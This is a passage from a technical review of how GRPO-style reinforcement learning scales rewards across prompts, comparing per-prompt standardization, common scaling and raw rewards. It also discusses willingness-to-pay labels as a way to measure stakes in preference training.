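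The theorem adds up the squared length of a prompt's gradient over all training steps. The total stays small if training soon reaches a point where no small change helps. With $n$ prompts and a starting success rate of $p_0$, the expected total is at most $2n(1-p_0)X^2$ without dividing rewards by their spread. Dividing multiplies this bound by roughly $\frac83$ times the average spread during training, or $\frac52$ times in a revised version of the paper. With the revised figure, GRPO has the better guarantee whenever the average spread is below 0.4, the spread of a prompt the model solves 20% or 80% of the time.

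The better guarantee doesn't prove that training is faster, because both figures are upper limits. The gradient also vanishes on a prompt where the model always fails, so a small total doesn't necessarily mean the model succeeds. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small spread amplifies the noise in those estimates.

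The variance also limits the curvature but doesn't determine it. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the second derivative of the success rate is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at $p=0.5$, where the variance is highest. Ge and colleagues measured Fisher information, a standard stand-in for curvature, in a real language model. They found a correlation of 0.34 with reward variance at the same training step and no meaningful correlation across different steps.

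Their main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they split into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard ones. They also report results on Level 2 of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows final accuracy in percent after 500 steps, averaged over three runs.

| | GSM8K easy | GSM8K hard | MATH Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt standardization | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
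| Common scaling | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Repeated runs of the same method varied by 0.4 to 1.5 points. The three methods progressed similarly for the first 100 steps, then the gap opened over the next 200 and stopped widening. A better-tuned learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap, because every method in the main comparison used the rate that worked best without division. An earlier version of the work, from 2025, also reported better stability and convergence on synthetic tasks, especially on harder problems.

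The advantage was less clear in a model with 7 billion parameters. On 256 training problems from MATH, accuracy late in training was 85.9% with standardization, 85.4% with common scaling and 86.1% without division, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. In a single run on a harder training set, standardization beat common scaling by about 2 points and no division by about 6 on held-out competition problems. Ge and colleagues attribute the tie on MATH partly to the small groups of eight, which limit how unequal the weights can become. They add that the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any constant factor that all prompts share.

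### When a step size becomes a change of objective

The theorem assumes that different prompts have exactly orthogonal features. A step on one prompt therefore doesn't change the expected reward on any other, which lets the proof treat each prompt separately. In effect, each prompt has its own parameters, like a row in the table described earlier. So the theorem supports the division when prompts cannot conflict, which is also when the choice of weights matters least.

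Optimizers routinely rescale gradients without changing what training aims for. If an optimizer multiplies the total gradient $\sum_x\nabla J_x$ by an invertible matrix, training still comes to rest only where that total is zero. Dividing each prompt's gradient *before* adding them up gives a different resting condition,

$$\sum_x\frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma_x}=0.$$

The two conditions coincide when the gradients are orthogonal, because orthogonal gradients sum to zero only if each one is zero. When gradients conflict, the conditions differ, and choosing the step size means choosing which prompts should do worse so that others can do better.

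Ge and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that are only roughly orthogonal. It still requires that no two prompts have opposing gradients, so it also excludes conflict between prompts. They measured 4,950 pairs of GSM8K questions, and only 66% had positively aligned gradients after 500 steps. Some of the negative values may be sampling noise, but as measured, about a third of the pairs violate the assumption.

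Small overlaps between gradients also add up. The average cosine between two prompts' gradients was 0.056 at that point, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction. If all gradients in a batch of 64 had the same length, the other 63 prompts would together push along the average prompt's gradient about 3.5 times as hard as that prompt's own gradient does. That push helps on average, which is good for training on similar mathematics problems. But it also means that learning on one prompt is far from independent of learning on the others, even though any two prompts' gradients are nearly orthogonal.

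Narrower training or more varied tasks can easily produce conflict. *ReSI-Math* (2026) retrained a model on a single problem, which raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16 but lowered its success on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 of 64 to 23. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on chat and mathematics one after the other. The model that learned mathematics first ended 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone. Training on one thing at a time is a harsher test than mixing prompts in every batch, so these results show that conflict is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary GRPO runs.

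A defender can reply that the reweighting is temporary. If the model can eventually solve every prompt, the objectives with and without division have the same endpoint, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* notes. This is a good reply for checkable problems that the model can learn to solve, provided training runs long enough.

For some other rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can change which response is best, even on a single prompt. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies models that learn to predict uncertain outcomes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two responses put the chance at 80% and 95%. Each earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The 95% response earns 0.17 more if the event happens and 1.39 less if it doesn't, an average of 0.14 less. Standardizing the two rewards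 makes the gap between them the same size in both cases. The overconfident response then has an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, an average of +0.6. The paper finds that GRPO pushes models towards overconfident predictions, while the version without division gives calibrated ones.

A developer can also speed up training without changing the objective. If a prompt is drawn twice as often but its gradient is halved, the expected update stays the same. Ge and colleagues test IS-GRPO, which adjusts how often it draws each prompt and keeps average success as its objective. It stops drawing prompts whose latest responses were all right or all wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison where the scaling rules tied, it reached 87.1%. The lead is small, but it suggests that a developer can train more on the prompts where learning is fastest without treating gains there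 as worth more.

### Rewards in unknown units

Developers often train one model on tasks with unrelated scoring systems. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses nine kinds of long-document tasks. It scores fact retrieval by exact match, rankings by a measure of ranking quality, and summaries by overlap with a reference summary. Nobody knows how many points of summary overlap are worth one correctly retrieved fact. If the training method only subtracts each prompt's mean score, the tasks whose scores vary most produce the largest advantages and can dominate training.

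*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) measured squared gradient lengths up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for other mathematics tasks, which is like giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times as high. The paper argues against this imbalance on the grounds that multi-task learning should treat all tasks equally. Standardizing advantages removes one source of imbalance, the scale of the rewards, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the length of a gradient also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the responses.

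To see why, suppose someone changes the scale on one prompt, so that each reward $r_i$ becomes $a r_i+b$ with $a>0$. The group's mean $m$ becomes $am+b$ and its spread $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, so the new advantage is

$$\begin{aligned}
A_i'&=\frac{(ar_i+b)-(am+b)}{a\sigma}\\
&=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}=A_i.
\end{aligned}$$

A developer who standardizes therefore can't accidentally give a task ten times the weight by marking it out of ten instead of out of one. This protection is most valuable when every prompt has its own scale. Weng and colleagues, for example, had a separate list of criteria for each writing prompt, and 0.2 points on one list may not mean the same as 0.2 on another.

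The argument is weak when rewards are binary and come from a single checker. A correct answer earns 1 on every problem, so the rewards already share a unit, and dividing by each prompt's reward spread only adds differences between prompts that the rewards did not contain. The curvature theorem covers exactly these rewards, so the two arguments mostly support standardization in different settings.

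With mixed tasks, the unknown unit often depends on the task's scoring system, not the individual prompt. In that case, one divisor per task is enough. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) endorses normalizing rewards across tasks, but its example is a fixed conversion that maps a known minimum and maximum to 0 and 1. Scores with the same range can still vary by very different amounts, so this conversion solves only part of the problem.

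Lv and colleagues instead divide by the root mean square of the spreads of all prompts in a task. Across their nine tasks, the average size of the advantages had a standard deviation of 54% of the mean with mean-centring only, 34% with per-prompt standardization and 18% with their method. Using one divisor per task thus balanced the tasks better than standardizing each prompt, and it preserves differences between prompts that share a scoring system. Combined with extra weights for difficulty, their method raised the average benchmark score from 62.2 to 63.0, a small gain that the scaling alone may not explain.

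Defenders can answer that using one divisor per task still assumes rewards are comparable across the task's prompts. A grader may use its scale differently from one prompt to the next, and in that case only per-prompt scaling is safe. But not knowing how the units compare doesn't show that one standard deviation is worth the same on every prompt. That assumption needs its own justification, perhaps a principle that every prompt should have equal influence.

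### More pressure on hard prompts

In large groups, the arcsine objective counts a gain at a 5% success rate 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%. Many developers would welcome this, because a problem that the model solves one time in twenty offers a chance to learn something new but may otherwise have little effect on training.

*POPE* (2026) illustrates the danger by training a model on a hard problem together with an easy one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up progress on the hard one. With an equally easy but unrelated problem, the model kept improving on the easy problem but stalled on the hard one. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found something similar on a larger scale. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose throughout training, but after about 300 steps the model was less likely than the starting model to solve a problem within 256 attempts. The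 paper's explanation is that training strengthened solutions to problems the model could already solve and suppressed others.

However, this decline occurred with GRPO itself in the paper's experiments, so GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts was not enough to prevent it. The paper's remedy was to change the training data, concentrating on problems with a low chance of success.

Some hard prompts also shouldn't get more weight in training. When Lv and colleagues built part of their training set, they discarded questions that two models both mostly failed, because they suspected the reference answers were wrong. Without such filtering, extra weight on rare successes can reward the model for reproducing mistakes in the data.

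The division also gives a prompt at 95% the same extra weight as one at 5%. Someone who wants to give extra weight only to hard prompts could divide by the group's mean reward instead. With binary rewards and large groups, a gain in $p$ then has weight $1/p$, which is 20 at $p=0.05$ and about 1.05 at $p=0.95$. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this rule and several other variants in short runs with a small model, and found that the choice of normalization made little difference at that scale.

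There is a possible defence of extra weight at both ends. Suppose a developer wants both at least one success in $K$ attempts and success on every attempt, values the two equally, and adds their probabilities:

$$\big[1-(1-p)^K\big]+p^K.$$

The weight on a gain in $p$ is then $K\big[(1-p)^{K-1}+p^{K-1}\big]$. With two attempts, this weight is the same at every success rate. With three, a gain at a success rate of 5% or 95% counts 1.8 times as much as one at 50%, and with four it counts 3.4 times as much. GRPO's ratio of 2.3 lies between 1.8 and 3.4, so its weights are close to what such a developer would choose.

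## The case for one reward scale across all prompts

The case for one reward scale assumes that differences in reward size between prompts are meaningful, whereas dividing by the spread makes sense if they are accidental. The wide prompt from the earlier example, with rewards from 0 to 1, offers more to gain than the narrow one, with rewards from 0.45 to 0.55, so on this view training should give it more weight. Weng and colleagues left out the division because it can make two such groups look alike. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated control tasks, where standardization gives equal weight to starting positions whose outcomes barely vary and those with the most to learn. The problem is smaller where spreads are similar. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the 95th percentile of the group spreads stayed within about three times the 5th.

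### A bias relative to a stated objective

Liu and colleagues argue for Dr. GRPO from the objective that training is supposed to maximize, which is the expected reward averaged over all questions. Deriving the gradient of that average never involves dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. GRPO does divide by it, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, an effect they call question-level difficulty bias. They object separately to how GRPO treats response length.

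Anyone who wants to maximize average reward has a good reason to drop the division, but Liu and colleagues don't show that average reward is the right goal.

With dense rewards, the division can also distort learning on a single prompt. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, proves this with three equally likely responses and groups of two. Standardizing a pair keeps only which response has the higher reward. The middle response ranks above one of the others and below the other, so on average its probability doesn't change, wherever its reward falls between the other two. The gradient of average reward, by contrast, would make the middle response less likely if the rewards were 0, 0.1 and 1, and more likely if they were 0, 0.9 and 1. This distortion fades in large groups, where the measured spread hardly varies from one sample to the next, but the unequal weights between prompts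 remain.

### One divisor for the whole batch

For reasoning tasks, *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of common scaling that divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch, typically 1,024 or more. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, describes a similar procedure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also adopts batch-level division, which it describes as "theoretically sound and marginally better".

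Hu, Liu and colleagues give three reasons for not dividing by the group's own standard deviation. One is the statistical problem that a response's reward contributes to the standard deviation it is divided by, so an unusually good response shrinks its own advantage. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Their proof covers a single prompt with normally distributed rewards. The effect vanishes as the group grows, so it differs from the problem Liu and colleagues describe, which larger groups don't solve.

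They also warn that advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal. Advantages can't explode, because their magnitude is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the division can still greatly magnify a tiny difference in reward. They also worry that GRPO teaches a model to beat its other responses to the same prompt instead of scoring well overall. This is a weak argument against the division in particular, because subtracting the group's mean also compares responses within a prompt, and their own method for reasoning tasks does this.

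### Why a common divisor preserves the weights

Let $m_x$ be the mean reward on prompt $x$ and $s$ the number that divides every advantage in the batch. Treating $s$ as fixed, the expected update, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt, is

$$\sum_x\frac{\nabla J_x}{s}=\frac1s\sum_x\nabla J_x.$$

The sum on the right is the update under mean-centring only. Dividing by a common $s$ changes its length but not its direction, so halving $s$ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. In the earlier example, a parameter change lowered the wide prompt's raw reward by 0.005 and raised the narrow prompt's by 0.001. Dividing both by the common spread of 0.29 gives a loss of 0.017 and a gain of 0.0034. The loss is still five times the gain, so the change is still a net loss.

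A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't change this comparison between prompts. Dividing the rewards by $s$ without changing the penalty acts like multiplying the penalty's strength by $s$ on every prompt. A developer who switches between the two methods may have to retune the learning rate and the penalty, but doesn't have to decide again which improvements matter most.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* relates common scaling to per-prompt standardization exactly:

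$$\frac{r_i-m_x}{\sigma_x}=\frac{s}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{r_i-m_x}{s}.$$

Standardization introduces the factor $s/\sigma_x$. Under standardization, the squared advantages in every group with unequal rewards sum to $G$. Under common scaling, they sum to $G\sigma_x^2/s^2$, so each prompt's share of the batch total matches its share of the reward variance. The wide prompt would have 99% of the total and the narrow prompt 1%, compared with half each under standardization. These shares measure the strength of the training signal. Common scaling still gives a one-point gain in reward the same weight for both prompts.

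### When the divisor changes between batches

The equivalence holds within one batch, but $s$ varies across batches, so the same gain can count for more in one batch than in another. A batch of only prompts like the narrow one would have a divisor of 0.041. Adding an equal number of wide prompts would raise the divisor to 0.29, and the narrow prompts would then count for about a seventh as much. With one prompt per batch, common scaling is the same as per-prompt standardization.

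Large, well-mixed batches mostly avoid this problem. Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts per batch. At that batch size, if rewards are binary and 47 of the groups have an average variance of 0.125, raising the remaining group's variance from zero to its maximum of 0.25 increases $s$ by only about 2%. But if a developer sorts prompts by task or difficulty and fills each batch with one kind, each kind gets its own divisor and the unequal weights return.

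The divisor also changes during training. If the typical spread falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as the model learns to solve most prompts, common scaling doubles the later updates relative to mean-centring. This acts like a learning rate that rises over time, which favours improvements the model can only make late in training.

Some implementations, including the one in *Magistral*, split each batch into minibatches for successive updates and compute the divisor on each minibatch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that statistics computed on small minibatches are noisy.

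If the code has already subtracted each group's mean, the advantages in a batch of complete groups average exactly zero, so subtracting the batch's mean changes nothing. But *REINFORCE++* also has a version that uses one response per prompt. That version has no group mean and subtracts only the batch's mean.

For example, suppose a batch contains equally many prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The batch's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every correct response has an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1. Most responses to the easy prompts become more likely and most responses to the hard ones less likely, whether or not they are better than usual for their prompt. These shared pushes cancel on average, as the effect of any constant baseline does, so the relative weights of the prompts stay the same, but each update is noisier. The standard deviation is also larger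 than the 0.3 it would be if each prompt's mean were subtracted first, because it includes the difference between easy and hard prompts.

### An argument from convergence

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models that act over several turns, argues that dividing all advantages by the same number preserves a guarantee of improvement, and that dividing by a different number for each prompt breaks it. The argument covers methods that clip each update, which caps the benefit from changing a response's probability too much at once. Dividing every advantage by $s$ divides the clipped objective by $s$, so the same policy maximizes it and any guarantee for the undivided method carries over.

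The guarantee itself has a short derivation when each prompt gets a single response. Let $A$ be a response's true advantage before any division, and $\rho$ its new probability divided by its old one. Averaging over prompts and over responses from the old policy,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb E[\rho A]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\min(\rho A,\operatorname{clip}(\rho)A)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

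The equality holds because advantages under the old policy average zero. The clipped objective in the middle can't exceed $\mathbb E[\rho A]$, because it takes the smaller of $\rho A$ and a clipped value. It equals zero if the policy doesn't change, so its maximum is at least zero, and maximizing it never lowers average reward.

Under per-prompt division, the same steps show only that if we divide each prompt's gain by its spread and add the results, the total never falls. That total can rise while average reward drops, as in the example of the wide and narrow prompts.

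The proof in *SeeUPO* is more general. It uses mirror learning, a theory in which each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for changing the policy. The theory guarantees improvement if that penalty is never negative. Hu, Fu and colleagues prove that when each prompt has its own divisor, some possible update makes the penalty negative unless every divisor equals 1.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

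- The model gives one response per prompt and the task ends there.
- Each response has a fixed, bounded reward.
- The model's parameters lie in a closed and bounded set.
- The group's mean equals the true expected reward, which requires very large groups.
- Each update finds the exact maximum of its objective.

The guarantee also requires clipping whole responses, so common scaling alone is not enough. *SeeUPO* lists no guarantee for GRPO or the group-baseline version of *REINFORCE++*, both of which clip individual tokens (words or parts of words).

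Training can still succeed without the guarantee, and per-prompt division did about as well as common scaling in the paper's own runs. The theorem is also a weaker argument against per-prompt division than it seems, because it lets each update choose among all possible policies. The best response probabilities can then be found separately for each prompt, so a different positive divisor for each prompt leaves the result unchanged, just as a common divisor does. The condition on the cost is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Per-prompt division can lower average reward only when prompts conflict.

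*SeeUPO* treats subtracting the batch's mean as equally harmless, which is true for its own method because the advantages already average zero. In general, shifting advantages is risky when the update uses clipping, because clipping depends on the advantage's sign. In another example from the paper, a shift of 10 turns an action's true advantage of −5 into +5. With a clipping limit of 20%, the update then raises the bad action's probability by up to 20% when it should lower it by up to 20%.

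### Raw rewards are weights too

Leaving rewards unstandardized is also a choice of weights, because it counts one reward point the same on every prompt. That is right only if the grader's points mean the same everywhere. A pass/fail checker, for example, would give the same reward for a correct answer to an easy sum as for a correct answer to a vital medical question.

Training on raw reward also gives equal gains in success rate equal value. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) points out that raising a success rate from near zero to 0.1 adds as much reward as raising one from 0.9 to 1. The second gain is often much easier, because the model only has to become more reliable at something it can already do. Training on raw reward can therefore favour polishing familiar skills over learning new ones, even though no one decided that the two were equally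 valuable.

The weights built into graders with finer scales are less obvious. Weng and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria a response meets and divide by the total weight of all the criteria, so the criteria score can't exceed 1 on any prompt. Meeting a criterion of weight 2 adds 0.2 to that score if the total weight is 10, but only 0.05 if it is 40. If a prompt also contains a hard constraint, such as a word limit, the constraint takes up part of the reward. When all parts count equally, the criteria make up half of the reward on a prompt without constraints and a third on a prompt with them, so adding a word limit reduces the value of each criterion by a third. Weng and colleagues don't divide by the spread, but their rewards are already normalized for each prompt.

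How often a prompt appears in training also affects how much weight it gets. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* studies requests for recommendations on Reddit, where an earlier method created a separate training example for each person who replied. A request that twenty people answered therefore counted twenty times as much as a request that one person answered. In the test data, about 5 people replied to the average request, but the average example came from a request with about 17 people replying. On a common reward scale, drawing a prompt twice as often has the same expected effect as doubling its rewards, so a developer who examines only the reward function will miss the weighting that comes from frequency.

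### Weights that a developer can correct

Defenders of a common scale can accept all this and reply that developers can at least inspect and correct its weights. A developer who thinks the medical answer matters ten times as much as the arithmetic problem can give it a reward of 10. Mean-centring and common scaling preserve that weighting, but per-prompt standardization removes it.

Matrenok and colleagues give a practical example in which the goal is for a model to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. As described earlier, this goal gives a gain the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. They prove that, with binary rewards and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, multiplying each prompt's reward by that weight achieves the goal if the weight is computed at $p^*$, the success rate the model would reach on the prompt at the optimum. They calculate $p^*$ from the starting model's success rate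 before training begins. With four attempts, a correct answer is worth about 2.05 on a prompt with $p^*=0.2$ and 0.004 on one with $p^*=0.9$. A developer can read these multipliers in advance, object to them and choose a different $k$.

The weights GRPO gives to prompts are harder to inspect. Davis and Recht call their own formula for finite groups "admittedly opaque", and with dense rewards there may be no fixed objective. A developer can still correct the weights after dividing by $\sigma_x$, but to give each reward point on a prompt a chosen weight $w$, they have to multiply the prompt's standardized advantages by $w\sigma_x$, which undoes the division.

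The reply shows that a common scale makes correction easier, but developers may still not make the correction. Weng and colleagues trained on 13,000 prompts, and few developers could set a weight for each by hand. Someone would also have to decide how much more a correct medical answer is worth than a correct sum, which a pass/fail checker doesn't measure.

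## The case for asking people how much each improvement matters

Rescaling rewards cannot show how much more one prompt matters than another, because every statistic of the rewards, such as a group's spread or a batch's standard deviation, depends on the units of the rewards. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers have to measure the stakes separately by asking people.

Many reward models already learn from human preferences. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these models' rewards still mostly fail to reflect what people care about, because of the kind of question developers ask.

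### What a preference reward model measures

The usual question is which of two responses to a prompt is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers turn the answers into rewards. They modify a language model to output a single number for each response, then fit those numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

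$$P(y_2\text{ preferred to }y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)]}}.$$

Solving for the difference in reward gives

$$r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A reward gap is the log-odds that a rater picks the better response. A gap of 2.2 means nine raters in ten prefer it, and a gap of 4.6 means 99 in 100 do. The gap measures how consistently raters choose the better response, which may differ from how much they care about the difference.

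Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the difference with two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Raters reject the worse response nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

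The opposite mistake is also possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that single comparisons can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. In both cases, the choices split evenly and the reward gap is zero.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the problem exactly. Suppose a rater perceives each response's true reward $r^*$ with some random error, whose typical size $q(x)$ differs between prompts. Then

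$$P(y_2\text{ preferred to }y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r^*(x,y_2)-r^*(x,y_1)]/q(x)}}.$$

Multiplying the true rewards and the error on one prompt by the same factor changes nothing a developer can observe. Raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time whether the true gap is 1 with errors of size 0.2 or 100 with errors of size 20.

A reward model trained on pairwise choices has, in effect, already divided each prompt's rewards by that prompt's rater noise before GRPO does any scaling. Mean-centring and common scaling preserve the relative sizes of these rewards, but those sizes reflect differences in how reliably raters choose. This weakens the case for a common scale when the rewards come from such choices.

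Most datasets don't measure reliability directly, because they typically contain one comparison of any two responses, and a single choice doesn't show how often people would make it. The reward model has to infer that frequency from similar pairs. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, usually apply one sensitivity parameter to every example, which treats all recorded preferences as equally decisive.

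### Two prompts and two models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always select the most preferred available model if its data show only which response is better on each prompt, no matter how many of these comparisons it has.

The proof needs only two available models that differ on two prompts. Model A gives safe medical advice but leaves a spelling error in a letter, while Model B corrects the letter but gives dangerous advice. One developer runs a health service, and another sells a proofreading tool that never shows medical answers to anyone. Both prefer safe advice and correct spelling, but they disagree about how much each improvement matters.

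| | Value of safe advice | Value of correct spelling | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Proofreading tool | 0.2 | 100 | B |

Because the developers agree on each prompt, they produce identical comparisons. An algorithm given identical data returns the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Choosing the model at random doesn't help, because one developer would still get the wrong model at least half the time.

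Whitfill and Slocum present this as a limit of ordinal data, which record only which option is better. Their proof covers more than that, because the two developers also agree about every gamble between responses to the same prompt. Data on such gambles would show how large one difference is relative to another *within* a prompt, but the algorithm would still fail because it would lack a comparison between prompts. A single question about which of the two models a developer prefers would supply that comparison, even though the answer is ordinal.

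The theorem also concerns the worst case. It rules out an algorithm that succeeds for every possible preference and every set of models, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model that isn't the best available, or how much worse that model is. If one available model is best on every prompt, pairwise choices are enough to find it.

Halpern and colleagues review bounds on the loss in a related problem, where raters with different values judge responses to one prompt. The measure is distortion, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. With one comparison per rater, the worst-case distortion of any method grows at least in proportion to how sharply raters' choices follow their values. More consistent raters make the worst case worse because, when people nearly always choose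 the response they value more, we can learn almost nothing about how much more they value it from how often they choose it, as with the spelling error and the medical advice.

None of this favours one scaling rule over another. If the units of reward carry no information about stakes, neither preserving nor standardizing them produces the right weights.

### Paying for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers for their willingness to pay, which economists have long used to measure how strongly people want things. A labeler sees two responses, chooses one, and states the most they would spend to get it instead of the other.

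Asking people how much they would pay for an improvement measures its value in a common unit, which comparisons alone don't provide. If someone would pay \$5 for one improvement and \$1 for another, the first is worth five times as much to them, even if the two improvements are on different prompts. Ordinary rating scales don't support this inference, because a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

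The reward model then learns to predict the payments. If $w_i$ is the stated payment for moving from response $y_i$ to $y_i'$, training minimizes

$$\sum_i\big[r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big]^2.$$

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, maximizing the average of this reward selects the most preferred model from any available set. The proof uses the additive form of preferences over models, which follows from the usual axioms for choice under risk. It also assumes that utility is linear in money, so each dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much they have already spent.

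They also adapt DPO, which treats $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as a response's implicit reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Ordinary DPO pushes the preferred response's implicit reward above the rejected one's. The cardinal version, CDPO, trains the model to make the gap between them equal the payment, so a small payment requires only a small change to the model.

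A developer using such rewards in GRPO would have to skip dividing by the spread of each prompt's rewards, because dividing would erase the measured differences in stakes between prompts.

### What the labelers provided

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments from five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience labeling language model outputs. The prompts and responces came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labelers reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing.

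In one example from the paper, a labeler compared a full answer to a question about data structures with a response that read only "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error, and rated the improvement 6.34. A pair of answers about the meaning of "nuclear family" received only 0.13, because both were accurate and one was merely more formal and informative.

On held-out pairs, the model trained on payments with CDPO predicted payments with 56% less squared error than the model trained on choices. This suggests that payments contain a learnable signal, but the comparison favours CDPO because the other method wasn't trained to predict payments.

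Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. That argument is weak because the model only requires the noise in people's choices on a given pair to be logistic. The sizes of the improvements across a whole dataset can follow any distribution.

### Three experiments

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge which model was better overall. Labelers gave choices and payments for each prompt, and DPO and CDPO each used this feedback to set the weights in a mixture of the two models. A method succeeded if it put more weight on a model the labeler considered at least as good as the other.

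Across 401 cases, CDPO succeeded in 90.3% and DPO in 83.3%, a statistically significant difference. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In 12 of those, the labeler was indifferent, so both methods counted as right. In the other 36, CDPO was right in 32 and DPO in 4.

This is good evidence that payments help when prompts conflict, although choices alone gave an acceptable answer in five cases out of six. Whitfill and Slocum may have inflated the difference by piloting several ways of arranging the labelling and expanding the one that looked promising.

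The second experiment used a reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. CDPO learned from the exact difference in reward between two responses, while DPO learned only which reward was higher. Both methods were used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. CDPO improved average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The methods performed similarly on pairs with small differences in reward, and CDPO's advantage grew as the differences did.

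This run shows how useful stakes are when a training method has perfect information about them. It didn't test whether people can report stakes, because the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results.

The third experiment used the same training procedure with the real payments. The table gives its results in percent. The first five rows show how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response on held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

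| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally weighted | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by rated importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differences of substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differences of style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO ranked about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but it did better on the important ones and worse on style, as one would expect from a method that takes stakes into account. The rated importance is the more independent check, because CDPO was trained on payments and the second row uses payments as weights.

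However, most of these figures are close to half, which is about what guessing would get. The paper reports no error bars for this experiment. The style results are consistent with 6 and 5 correct out of 9, so there may have been very few style pairs.

Arena-Hard compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4. Whitfill and Slocum correctly say that CDPO won almost 55% more of these comparisons than the baseline, but the gain was 2.1 percentage points, and CDPO and the baseline each lost to GPT-4 at least 94% of the time. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

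The size of the benefit also depends heavily on $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. CDPO's lead on the payment-weighted measure was 3.9 points at $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the table, but 28.4 points at 0.01 and 5.4 points at 0.25. At 0.25, though, both methods ranked only 34% of pairs correctly, well below chance, so that comparison is hard to interpret.

### Hypothetical money

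The labelers said what they would pay but never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists often find real and hypothetical payments to be fairly similar. But the studies they rely on mostly concern goods people buy for themselves, whereas a labeler is pricing an answer to a stranger's question and won't suffer if, for example, its medical advice is wrong.

Economists have a standard way to encourage honest answers, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A person states the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If that price is below the stated maximum, the person buys the item at that price, and otherwise there is no sale. Overstating the maximum risks paying more than the item is worth to them, and understating it risks missing a good deal, so the best strategy is to be truthful.

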